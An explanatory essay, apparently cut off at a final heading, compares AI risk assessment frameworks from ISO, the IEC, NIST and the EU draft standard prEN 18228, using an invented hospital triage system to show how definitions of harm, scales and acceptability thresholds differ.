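# Whether one standard AI risk assessment can serve technical, ethical and policy experts

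## What a risk assessment is and what would count as a common one

An AI risk assessment is a structured study of what harm an artificial intelligence system could do, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Companies run these assessments before they release a system, and some laws require them. Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and policy makers all do this work, mostly with methods from their own fields. An engineer might estimate how often a component fails. A lawyer might ask whether the system treats two similar people differently, and a policy maker might ask what happens to a labour market when thousands of firms buy the same product. A common assessment would have to cover these different harms and still let readers compare results.

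### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as ice on a doorstep. The harm in this example is a broken wrist. Likelihood is the chance that somebody breaks a wrist there this winter, severity is how bad the break is, and risk combines the two.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, usually known as Guide 51, divides likelihood into three parts. (ISO and IEC are the two main international standards bodies, and the IEC covers electrical technology.) In the doorstep example, the parts are how many people use the step, how often one of them slips (which salt reduces), and whether there is a handrail to help them avoid a fall.

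*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the example of a sea crossing to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is the same hazard for everybody, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. By the same reasoning, an AI model that can write malicious software is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

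Assessing the risk from the icy doorstep takes three steps. Identification means noticing the ice and thinking of who might cross it. Analysis means estimating how likely a fall is and how bad it would be. Evaluation means comparing that estimate with what the household is willing to accept. Salting the doorstep goes beyond assessment into risk management, the wider activity that also includes reducing, monitoring and reporting risks. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard that practitioners call ISO 31000, lists the three steps in this order. Guide 51 includes identification in analysis, so it has two steps, but the work is the same.

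In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) place a planning stage first, in which the assessors decide what they are assessing and how much risk they will accept. It makes sense to set this limit early because a team that has already seen the results can choose a limit to fit them.

### Two official definitions of risk

In ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and according to a note, the effect can be "positive, negative or both". In Guide 51, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. So the ISO 31000 definition includes gains and depends on whose objectives the assessors have in mind, while the Guide 51 definition includes only a few kinds of loss.

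Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and decides who needs a doctor now and who can wait. Assessors who follow Guide 51 will ask how often the system would tell someone having a heart attack to wait, and how much worse off that patient would be. They won't count shorter queues when they assess the risk. Assessors who follow ISO 31000 start from the hospital's objectives, such as treating more patients, staying within budget and keeping the public's trust. Their assessment therefore covers shorter queues as well as missed heart attacks, and it also covers bad press, even though that injures nobody.

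Now suppose the system is worse at understanding patients who write in a second language, and makes them wait longer. Under Guide 51, the longer wait is harm only if it makes one of them sicker, although a lawyer would see possible discrimination even if they all recovered. Under ISO 31000, the unequal wait matters only if it affects something the hospital has adopted as an objective, such as equal treatment or avoiding lawsuits. An assessment could therefore use either definition and never examine the unequal wait.

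Summaries of these documents can blur the difference. Ziosi and colleagues base their paper's structure on ISO 31000 and much of its safety content on Guide 51. They describe the Guide as concerned with harm to "people, society and infrastructure", but the Guide's own definition of harm does not include society. Translation can also cause confusion. IEC's *risk* (2013), an entry in its technical vocabulary, has a note warning that the French *risque* can also mean a hazard.

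The disagreement over gains is probably the easier one to settle. The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor (2021) in New Zealand argues that a society has to weigh the upside of uncertainty in order to progress. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as uncertainty plus damage, which leaves out gains, but they include gains when somebody has to decide whether to take a risk. "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" they write, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Either way, someone weighs the shorter queues against the missed heart attacks at some stage. If the definition leaves out a kind of harm, that omission is not so easy to fix.

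### Putting numbers on risk

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

A more common habit is to boil the list down to one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from a Dutch university's engineering textbook, gives the formula for expected harm, which is probability times damage: E(d) = p × d. If the probability is per year and the damage is in euros, the answer comes out in euros per year. Here is the formula applied to two invented scenarios for the hospital:

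| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Expected harm per year | Chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system goes down for a day | 0.5 | €40,000 | €20,000 | 0.501 |
| A faulty update sends emergency patients home | 0.001 | €20 million | €20,000 | 0.001 |

The two scenarios contribute equally to the total of €40,000 a year. But the hospital should expect the outage about every second year and can budget for it, whereas the faulty update will very likely never happen and would be a disaster if it did. This is why Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading and prefer "probability and consequence". They instead use the sums in the last column, which are calculated by adding up the probabilities from the worst scenario onward, assuming the scenarios are mutually exclusive. Plotting these sums against damage gives a risk curve.

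Curves can be hard to rank. If one system's curve is higher than another's for small accidents but lower for large ones, neither system is simply riskier. Assessors can force a ranking by giving every level of damage a weight and averaging, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information.

To fill in the table in euros, somebody also had to put a price on injured patients. Kaplan and Garrick show how to avoid this by letting damage have several dimensions. In their example table, for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, each cell holds the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation, so nobody had to decide how many small doses equal one large one. The hospital could report injuries and leaked medical records in the same way, without converting either into the other.

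When assessors lack good numbers they often turn to a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. This is a simple one, with invented boundaries:

| | Minor (under €100,000) | Serious | Catastrophic (over €10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely (over 1 in 10 a year)** | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Rare (under 1 in 100 a year)** | Low | Low | Medium |

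Both the likely, minor outage and the rare, catastrophic faulty update are rated "medium" on the grid. Like the multiplication, the grid hides the difference between them. Matrices also have other faults.

### Process, scale and threshold

Two hospitals could both fill in a risk matrix and still agree on very little. They have a common process if they follow the same steps in the same order. They have a common scale if they also mean the same thing by "likely" and "catastrophic" and have an agreed way of comparing a broken bone with a leaked medical record. They have a common threshold if they also agree on which risks are unacceptable, for instance by both refusing to run any system with a "high" risk.

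A common process is the easiest part to get. ISO already offers ISO 31000 as "a common approach to managing any type of risk", whatever the industry. Thresholds exist too, but within particular industries, and Ziosi and colleagues cite two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These figures don't show which industry is stricter, because an hour of flying and a year of running a reactor are different units, and a failed aircraft and a single death are different events. ISO/IEC Guide 51 does not require a universal number either. It defines tolerable risk as the level that is accepted "in a given context based on the current values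 of society", so thresholds can differ between uses and change over time.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, are further from agreement than either of those industries. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' criteria are mostly capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A capability is a hazard, so a capability threshold doesn't specify how likely or severe the harm is. Many developers also report marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, but they use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. Two companies can therefore both report a small increase and mean different things by it. If each company compares its model with a competitor's latest one, the total risk can keep rising while every report shows only a small increase.

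### What "holistic" adds

A holistic assessment covers physical, economic, social and rights-related harms together. That is a demand about breadth, and the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an idea of how much breadth. For Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, the raw material was other people's lists. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and taxonomies. The first version, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), came out in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The current classification has seven domains and 24 groups, listed here in shortened form from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*:

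| Domain | Groups |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared picture of reality |
| Malicious actors | Disinformation and surveillance; fraud and manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
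| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

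The headline number counts entries in overlapping lists, so the same danger can appear many times. Slattery and colleagues could place 1,506 of the entries in the groups, and the rest lacked detail or did not fit their definition of a risk. The word "risk" is also used more loosely here than in the doorstep example. It covers harms such as fraud, hazards such as a dangerous capability, and conditions that make other hazards worse, such as a competitive race between developers. The classification sorts entries by cause and domain, not by likelihood or severity, so it helps identify risks but does not analyse them.

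Even so, Guide 51's definition of harm would cover little of the field shown in the table. Environmental damage and weapons fit it directly. Discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power fit only where they lead to injury or damage. A single published list is not a safe substitute, because many of the lists have gaps. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7% of the frameworks, and AI welfare appears in 3%. Frameworks also use the same term for different things. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" means a model leaking its training data in one framework and freedom from government surveillance in another.

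### Why people want a common procedure, and why others doubt it

If the hospital has to choose between two products, it needs both suppliers to report in the same terms. A regulator who wants stricter rules for high-risk systems needs "high" to mean the same thing in every file. Slattery and colleagues quote a statement from the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for the two governments, that calls shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for risk management that works across borders. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that the many separate efforts on frontier AI may duplicate one another and leave people unsure which guidance applies where.

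Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same quantified risk. If so, assessors who disagree mostly need to share their information. But this argument concerns probabilities, and two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to count an unequal wait as damage.

Sceptics think that different questions need different methods, and some object to the use of probabilities. The book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* accepts that risk in safety is usually defined as a combination of probability and severity, but argues that this definition is misplaced in security because probability is the wrong notion there. A pipe bursts at some rate, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw in a program decides whether to use it. A broader objection bears on much of AI, where knowledge of probabilities and outcomes is limited. Aven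 (2010), in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, reports that the policy scholar Andy Stirling considers it irrational and unscientific to use risk assessment without strong knowledge of both.

Kaplan and Garrick's reply is to treat probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about an event that has never happened. They say that someone with too little data has no alternative to using it. This works as a defence of making estimates, but it gives less support for comparing them, because when evidence is scarce, two careful assessors may start from different beliefs and have little to bring them into agreement.

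Risks to fundamental rights raise a separate difficulty. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests of what a model can do are a poor guide to these risks, and that such harms remain hard to translate into the terms of risk management. Even with a better estimate of likelihood, the hospital would not know how many minutes of unequal waiting weigh as much as one missed heart attack. All of these objections are much stronger against a common scale than against a common process. A security team and a human rights lawyer can both identify, analyse and evaluate risks, even if the team produces a list of exploitable flaws and the lawyer a judgment about whether an interference with privacy was justified.

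## General frameworks from ISO and NIST

The documents that come closest to worldwide agreement on assessing AI risk are published by ISO and the IEC, and by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. The committee responsible for ISO 31000 has 62 participating members and 25 observers, according to ISO. These frameworks set out the steps of an assessment but let users set the scale of harm and the limit on acceptable risk.

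### ISO 31000 and its guidance for AI

An organisation that follows ISO 31000 first sets the scope, the context (where the system will run and whom it will affect) and the criteria for measuring and accepting risk. It then identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks. Next, it acts on them, a step called treatment. Throughout, it consults people, monitors the risks and keeps records.

Treating a risk can mean making the system safer, but Ziosi and colleagues note that it can also mean transferring the risk to somebody else or accepting it. For example, the hospital with the AI triage system could buy insurance against lawsuits. That would lower the hospital's risk but would not help a patient whose heart attack the system missed.

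ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, applies the same steps to AI. It lists typical sources of risk, such as opaque models, complex surroundings and technology that isn't ready for the job. It recommends using incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and interviews with experts to work out what could go wrong. Assessors should also consider whether the safeguards might fail. At the hospital, they might look up triage errors elsewhere, watch nurses use the system, and consider what happens when the nurse meant to check its decisions is too busy.

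ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) labels both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 "certifiable", but only ISO/IEC 42001 is.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text without changes.

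Senior managers first adopt an AI policy and make sure the organisation has objectives that fit it. The organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable and assesses its risks against them. It then chooses controls, which are measures that change or maintain a risk, and checks the 38 reference controls in an annex for any it has missed. It doesn't have to use all 38, but it must justify each one it includes or leaves out. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The organisation repeats the assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes, and internal auditors check that the whole arrangement works.

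A certificate covers how an organization manages AI risk. A certified hospital, for example, has shown that it has a working procedure for deciding which AI risks to accept, but not that the risk from its triage system is low.

### Risk to the hospital and impact on its patients

For the risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives" and works out the consequences for itself, individuals and societies. In a separate impact assessment, it determines how the AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must then "consider" the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment.

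At this last step, risk assessors can set aside a harm that the impact assessment found. Suppose the hospital's objectives for the triage system are shorter queues and fewer missed emergencies, and the impact assessment finds that patients who write in a second language wait 20 minutes longer. The risk assessors read the finding, note that it threatens neither objective, and take no further action. The longer wait then gets no risk level, nobody compares it with the hospital's criteria, and no manager has to sign for accepting it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text includes addressing the impacts in its definition of an impact assessment, but the clause that sets the requirements covers only determining and documenting them and considering the results. The hospital also decides which outsiders, if any, see those results.

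The hospital can close this gap by making equal treatment an objective, and where the law forbids the unequal wait, its objectives must take the law into account. A good auditor might also question assessors who read such a finding and did nothing. But all of these protections depend on the law or on somebody's good judgment. A hospital with narrow objectives in a country with weak discrimination law could follow every step and still leave the wait unchanged.

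In practice, the two assessments can overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes how the company StackAware carried out both. The company's risk assessment included political bias and copyright infringement, even though these can hurt people outside the company. The Alliance also says the standard is less prescriptive about how to do the impact assessment.

ISO and the IEC have since published guidance on that part in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42005. It covers the models in the system, where the system will run, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, its possible failures and misuse, and the measures to deal with them. One heading covers the languages of the area, which might lead the hospital to consider its second-language patients before it buys anything. Annexes explain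 how to use the document with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 and provide a taxonomy of harms and benefits. The taxonomy helps assessors name harms consistently, but they can still disagree about how bad a harm is.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and meant for any sector. It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation as a whole. It assigns responsibility, trains staff and brings people from different disciplines and backgrounds into decisions.
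- Map covers a particular system in its setting. Assessors record its purpose, its users, the relevant laws, and the likelihood and size of each impact they have identified, good or bad.
- Measure covers testing. Assessors choose metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and examine safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. They also write down which risks they can't measure.
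- Manage covers decisions. The organisation decides whether to go ahead at all, ranks the risks, and then mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts them.

The unequal wait would be harder to overlook under the NIST framework. Map covers impacts on people, so assessors would estimate the wait's likelihood and size even if it threatened none of the hospital's objectives, and Measure has a separate item for fairness. However, the final decision still depends on the hospital's "risk tolerance", which the hospital sets itself.

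Under one item in the Manage function of NIST's framework, organisations document the risk that remains for buyers and users, defined as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The framework doesn't supply the common unit needed to add these risks together.

### What a crosswalk proves

A company that sells AI in several countries may want to follow both NIST and ISO without doing everything twice. For this purpose NIST publishes crosswalks, tables that match items in its framework to items in another. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST based on the final draft and not on the published standard, includes these matches:

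| NIST item | Matched text in ISO/IEC 42001 | What that text requires |
|---|---|---|
| Determine and document risk tolerances (Map 1.5) | Clause 6.1.1 | Criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks |
| Demonstrate that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the tolerance (Measure 2.6) | Clause 8.2, plus guidance on testing, monitoring and event logs | For clause 8.2, risk assessments at planned intervals or after significant changes, with records of the results |
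| Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers (Measure 1.3) | Clauses 6.1.2 and 9.2.2, plus guidance on impact assessment | For clause 9.2.2, a programme of impartial internal audits of the management system |

A match means that both documents cover the same topic, so a company with a file for one framework can see where it belongs in the other. But a company that meets one requirement may not meet the matching one. If it assesses its risks on schedule and finds that the system is dangerous, it has satisfied clause 8.2 but failed Measure 2.6. Similarly, a company might conduct an internal audit of its management system without ever looking closely at the AI.

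The match on risk tolerances is the most accurate of the three but the least informative, because both documents require the organisation to have a limit without specifying what it should be.

Many of the other matches point to the annex of implementation guidance, and organisations don't have to justify leaving that guidance out. The crosswalk also contains errors, such as labelling item B.3.2 "Management review inputs" in one row and "AI roles and responsibilities" in another. It works as an index, but an auditor would be unwise to treat it as proof that the two frameworks are equivalent.

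### Agreement on steps, without numbers

The texts suggest that so many parties could agree because the frameworks leave decisions to the user wherever industries differ. ISO says any organisation can customise ISO 31000. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and a note lets each organisation choose its definition of risk, including the one in Guide 51. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and the resulting framework offers "flexibility to organizations of all sizes".

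There is a good case for writing standards without numerical limits. A limit that suits a hospital would not suit a film recommendation service, and a committee would probably struggle to agree on one for both. The steps in the standards still have some force, because they require an organisation to write down its criteria, name the person who accepts the remaining risk and keep records that an auditor can check.

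Sector bodies can then add detail. In November, the OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, published a framework for examining how banks use AI, with its own risk tiers and a method for assigning them. The OCC calls both "illustrative", so even within one industry it has not set a fixed scale.

The objection is that two assessments can follow the rules and still be impossible to compare. Suppose two hospitals buy the same triage system. Each sees 100,000 patients a year, and both accept the supplier's estimate that, for every 50,000 patients, the system sends home one who is seriously ill. Hospital A measures likelihood per patient and calls anything below 1 in 10,000 rare. It rates the risk "medium" and goes ahead. Hospital B measures likelihood per year. It expects two such patients annually, calls that likely, rates the risk "high" and cancels the contract. Both could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate,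 and someone who saw only the ratings would think Hospital A had bought a safer product.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process whose repeated assessments "can produce consistent, valid and comparable results". But each organisation designs its own process, so this requirement helps Hospital A compare its results with last year's but not with Hospital B's. If both hospitals published their criteria, a reader could see how they differ and convert one rating into the other. The standard doesn't require them to publish these, only to keep records. Even with published criteria, conversion would fail for harms that have no natural unit, such as the unequal wait.

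A common scale is easier to build inside one organisation. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that would combine cybersecurity, privacy, supply chain, AI and other technology risks, and express them in financial, mission and reputational terms. An executive could then compare a software flaw with a biased model. But these terms measure the organisation's own losses, so the hospital would count the patients' longer wait mainly as bad publicity, and would not count it at all if the press never found out.

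Irigoyen and colleagues find that research on AI risk often lacks a "coherent, universally applicable framework". In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls global risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

### Where frontier AI strains the frameworks

ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. In a February 2026 review from the University of Oxford, Ziosi and colleagues examine each stage of the risk management process for problems that frontier AI creates. They sort the open problems into three kinds, because each needs a different response: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of agreed practices.

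There is no consensus, for example, on how well safeguards for frontier AI work. Engineers in older industries know from long experience how often a safeguard fails, but many frontier AI safeguards are recent, and some have no track record in real use. Even with better documentation, an assessor who follows ISO/IEC 23894 would have little evidence for estimating how often they fail.

Setting the boundaries of an assessment is one area where frontier AI conflicts with established practice. ISO/IEC 42001 requires each organisation to determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer, but in frontier AI these roles overlap. Google and Microsoft each act as both producer and provider, and a customer that trains a model further on its own data starts to look like a producer. There is no standard way to list who depends on whom, so a risk can go unmanaged because two companies each consider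 it the other's responsibility.

The assessment of misuse is an example of poor implementation. Several frameworks call for assessors to consider how people might misuse a system, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires this for foreseeable misuse. Yet according to the review, most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

Some of the review's classifications are debatable. It classifies developers' inconsistent baselines for marginal risk as a problem of poor implementation, which implies that developers are misapplying an agreed method. But it also reports that they have no shared baseline, which looks more like a lack of agreement. The distinction matters because stricter auditing can make companies follow a common scale only if one exists.

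### Revisions under way in 2026

NIST's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, states that version 1.0 of the framework "is being revised", but NIST had not released a new version by early December 2026. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", and NIST has renamed its AI topic page to match, but that page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. NIST also added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note in April 2026 for another profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water.

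The revision may narrow the range of harms the framework covers. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Misinformation is one of the seven domains in the MIT classification, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. If NIST complies, the two frameworks will still share most of their steps but will direct assessors to different harms.

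ISO 31000 is also due for replacement. A third edition is at the committee draft stage, and comments on that draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to ISO's timetable. The 2018 edition remains current until the new one appears. In a 2026 keynote for a summit of the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff reported that no consensus standards existed yet for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions.

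## The European draft standard for AI risk management

Article 9 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights together. The ISO and NIST frameworks, by contrast, are voluntary. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, are drafting a standard, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), that explains how to comply with Article 9. If the European Commission accepts the finished version and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

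### What Article 9 requires

The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", here the company that supplies the hospital's triage system, and the hospital has fewer.

Article 9 requires the supplier to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate and evaluate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and update the assessment with what it learns after the sale. The supplier must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give users the information they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but Article 9 sets no figure for "acceptable".

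The article covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users. If thousands of firms automate the same job, no single supplier can prevent the resulting unemployment through design, so the assessment excludes much of what concerns the policy maker. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties and their own code of practice.

The European Commission considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for a related duty, the quality management system in Article 17, and found it unsuitable. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited "foundational differences" over the concept of risk as one reason. The scope of prEN 18228 excludes "risk faced by organizations", so the supplier can't treat the patients' longer wait as merely a threat to its reputation.

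### From hazard to monitoring

The draft is 71 pages long. DIN, the German standards body, sells its bilingual edition from €173.40 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, has a free preview that includes the contents list, the scope and most of the definitions. The steps below come from the clause titles, and the triage examples are invented.

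| Clause | Step | What the triage supplier might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Set criteria for acceptable risk, plan the work and check that staff are competent | Decide how many missed emergencies would be too many |
| 6.2 | Identify hazards from the system's purpose, characteristics and foreseeable misuse | Notice that the model understands second-language writers less well |
| 6.3 | Estimate the risks | Work out how often these patients wait longer, and what happens to them |
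| 7 | Evaluate the risks | Compare the estimates with the criteria |
| 8 | Test, including in real-world conditions | Run a trial in one hospital |
| 9 | Control the risks and evaluate what remains | Retrain the model, or send these patients straight to a nurse |
| 10 | Evaluate the overall remaining risk | Ask whether all the leftover risks together are acceptable |
| 11–12 | Review the work, collect information before and after sale, and act on it | Study hospitals' complaints and fix the model |

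Engineers could do most of the testing, but someone with legal training would have to help identify the rights at stake. The committee that wrote the draft also wrote a standard on the skills that professional AI ethicists need.

Between hazard and harm, the draft adds a "hazardous situation", in which people are exposed to the hazard. The model's weakness with second-language text is a hazard. A patient who describes chest pain in a second language is in a hazardous situation. Harm follows if the model misinterprets the description and the nurse doesn't catch the error. Separating these steps shows the supplier several points at which it could prevent harm.

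### A longer wait can count as harm

CEN and CENELEC adapted the definition of harm from ISO/IEC Guide 51. In the draft, harm is injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Interference means impairing the protection a right provides, and according to a note it "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". For example, covert surveillance can interfere with someone's privacy even if they never learn of it.

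Assessors using the ISO documents could overlook the second-language patients' longer wait, but prEN 18228 requires the supplier to ask whether the wait interferes with the right to non-discrimination, even if every patient recovers. For protected characteristics, the draft refers to Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which lists language. If the wait does interfere with that right, the supplier records it in the same file as the missed heart attacks.

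The draft's definition is also narrower because it counts damage to property and the environment as harm only where it can lead to injury or interference with rights, while Guide 51 counts such damage as harm in itself. Under the draft's definition, an AI system that wasted a great deal of water without affecting anybody's health or rights would cause no harm.

Rights also vary more than injuries do. The draft distinguishes rights that private companies have a special legal responsibility to protect, for example under data protection or anti-discrimination law, from rights that only states must protect. A patient with a broken wrist may therefore have a different legal claim against a public hospital than against a private clinic, even though the injury is the same. The draft also notes that the scope of rights can change over time.

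### Objective criteria, but no acceptable level

The supplier must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This compromise has a precedent: the scope of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, contains almost the same sentence. ISO 14971 applies to products as different as bandages and pacemakers, and prEN 18228 also has to work across different settings, including hospitals, schools and border control.

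The word "objective" should stop a supplier from writing a criterion such as "we accept risks that seem small to us". The draft has an annex on the evidence behind acceptability criteria, and it describes consulting affected people as useful for setting them. It also recognises "proxies", such as advocacy groups, who can speak for people the supplier would struggle to reach.

A criterion can be precise and well documented but still lax. One triage supplier might accept a ten-minute difference in average waits between language groups and another only two minutes, and both limits are easy to check. If each supplier had some evidence for its choice, both could plausibly follow the standard, and the hospital would learn little from knowing that they had. The draft also doesn't require a numerical measure of severity, so one supplier might report the difference in minutes while the other describes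 it as "moderate".

Outside checks may not settle the matter, because under the AI Act, suppliers of most listed high-risk systems, including triage systems, assess their own compliance. A triage system that is also a medical device may need an outside assessor, but for the others, the same company would set the limit, measure the risk and declare that the system had passed.

The compromise of letting each supplier choose its own limit seems to conflict with the European Commission's review criteria. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission will check that standards are clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and that their tests are reproducible. But the same checklist warns against interpreting legal requirements in standards, and a figure for how much discrimination is acceptable would come close to doing that. Standards writers would therefore have trouble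 with the Commission whether they fixed a level for rights or left it completely open. A requirement to publish the criteria might be a workable middle course.

### Whether rights can be scored and weighed

Critics of this approach object that a right isn't a quantity. A carmaker that reduces deaths from ten to one has made a safer car, but if an employer stops discriminating against nine applicants out of ten, the tenth still has the same complaint. On this view, calling some level of violations "acceptable" gives a company permission to wrong some people.

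They also object to offsetting. Suppose the triage system saves 90,000 patients ten minutes each but delays 10,000 second-language patients by 20 minutes each. Adding up the minutes gives a large net gain, but the delayed patients get none of it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" that protect individuals even when overriding those rights would make society better off overall. Jürgen Habermas made a related objection to courts that balance rights against other goals, arguing that rights lose their strict priority once judges treat them as values to be traded.

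Defenders reply that European courts have weighed rights for decades. Most rights are what the draft calls "qualified", meaning that the law permits interference under certain conditions. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, an interference must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. An interference that meets these conditions does not violate the right. For example, a hospital that reads a patient's records to treat an emergency interferes with the patient's privacy, but usually lawfully.

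Human rights specialists also use the vocabulary of risk. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a guide to rights assessments that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law produced together with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Assessors using the guide deliberate with affected people on the "severity and likelihood" of negative impacts. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method also grades impacts on rights. Since 2018, EU data protection law has required companies to assess necessity, proportionality and risks to people's rights before they process data in especially risky ways.

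The appeal to courts is weaker than it first seems, because a supplier's position differs from a court's. A judge is independent, hears the person affected and gives public reasons for a decision that a higher court can overturn, whereas a supplier judges its own product, often before any patient has used it. Courts also weigh an interference against public interests or other people's rights, while a supplier will be tempted to weigh it against the cost of fixing the model. A supplier's acceptability criteria are also not a law, so they can't meet the Charter's requirement that the law provide for the interference.

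A few rights are absolute, meaning that no circumstances justify interfering with them. The right not to be tortured is the standard example. Suppose an AI tool helps officials assess asylum claims, and a wrong assessment could lead them to deport someone to a country where the person would face torture. Neither the tool nor a human official can guarantee that this will never happen. If risk assessors had to reject every system with a probability of such an error above zero, they would have to reject human decision-making as well as every AI tool.

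The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *Saadi v. Italy* (2008). It asked whether a man facing deportation ran a real risk of ill-treatment, which is a question about likelihood, but it refused to weigh that risk against the danger he might pose to the public if he stayed.

Estimating how often and how seriously a system will interfere with a right is compatible with taking rights strictly, and without an estimate nobody would know which problem to fix first. The objection to offsetting is much stronger than the objection to estimating. An assessment could meet it by not counting shorter queues as compensation for discrimination, and by requiring the supplier to justify each interference separately.

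ISO 14971 has a separate clause on benefit-risk analysis, which lets a manufacturer argue that a device's medical benefits outweigh a risk that fails its criteria. The European draft, prEN 18228, has no clause with that title, though a supplier could still consider benefits when it sets its risk criteria. The draft's guidance on criteria for interference with rights is in Annex C, which is "informative" and so sets no requirements.

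### A model borrowed from climate science

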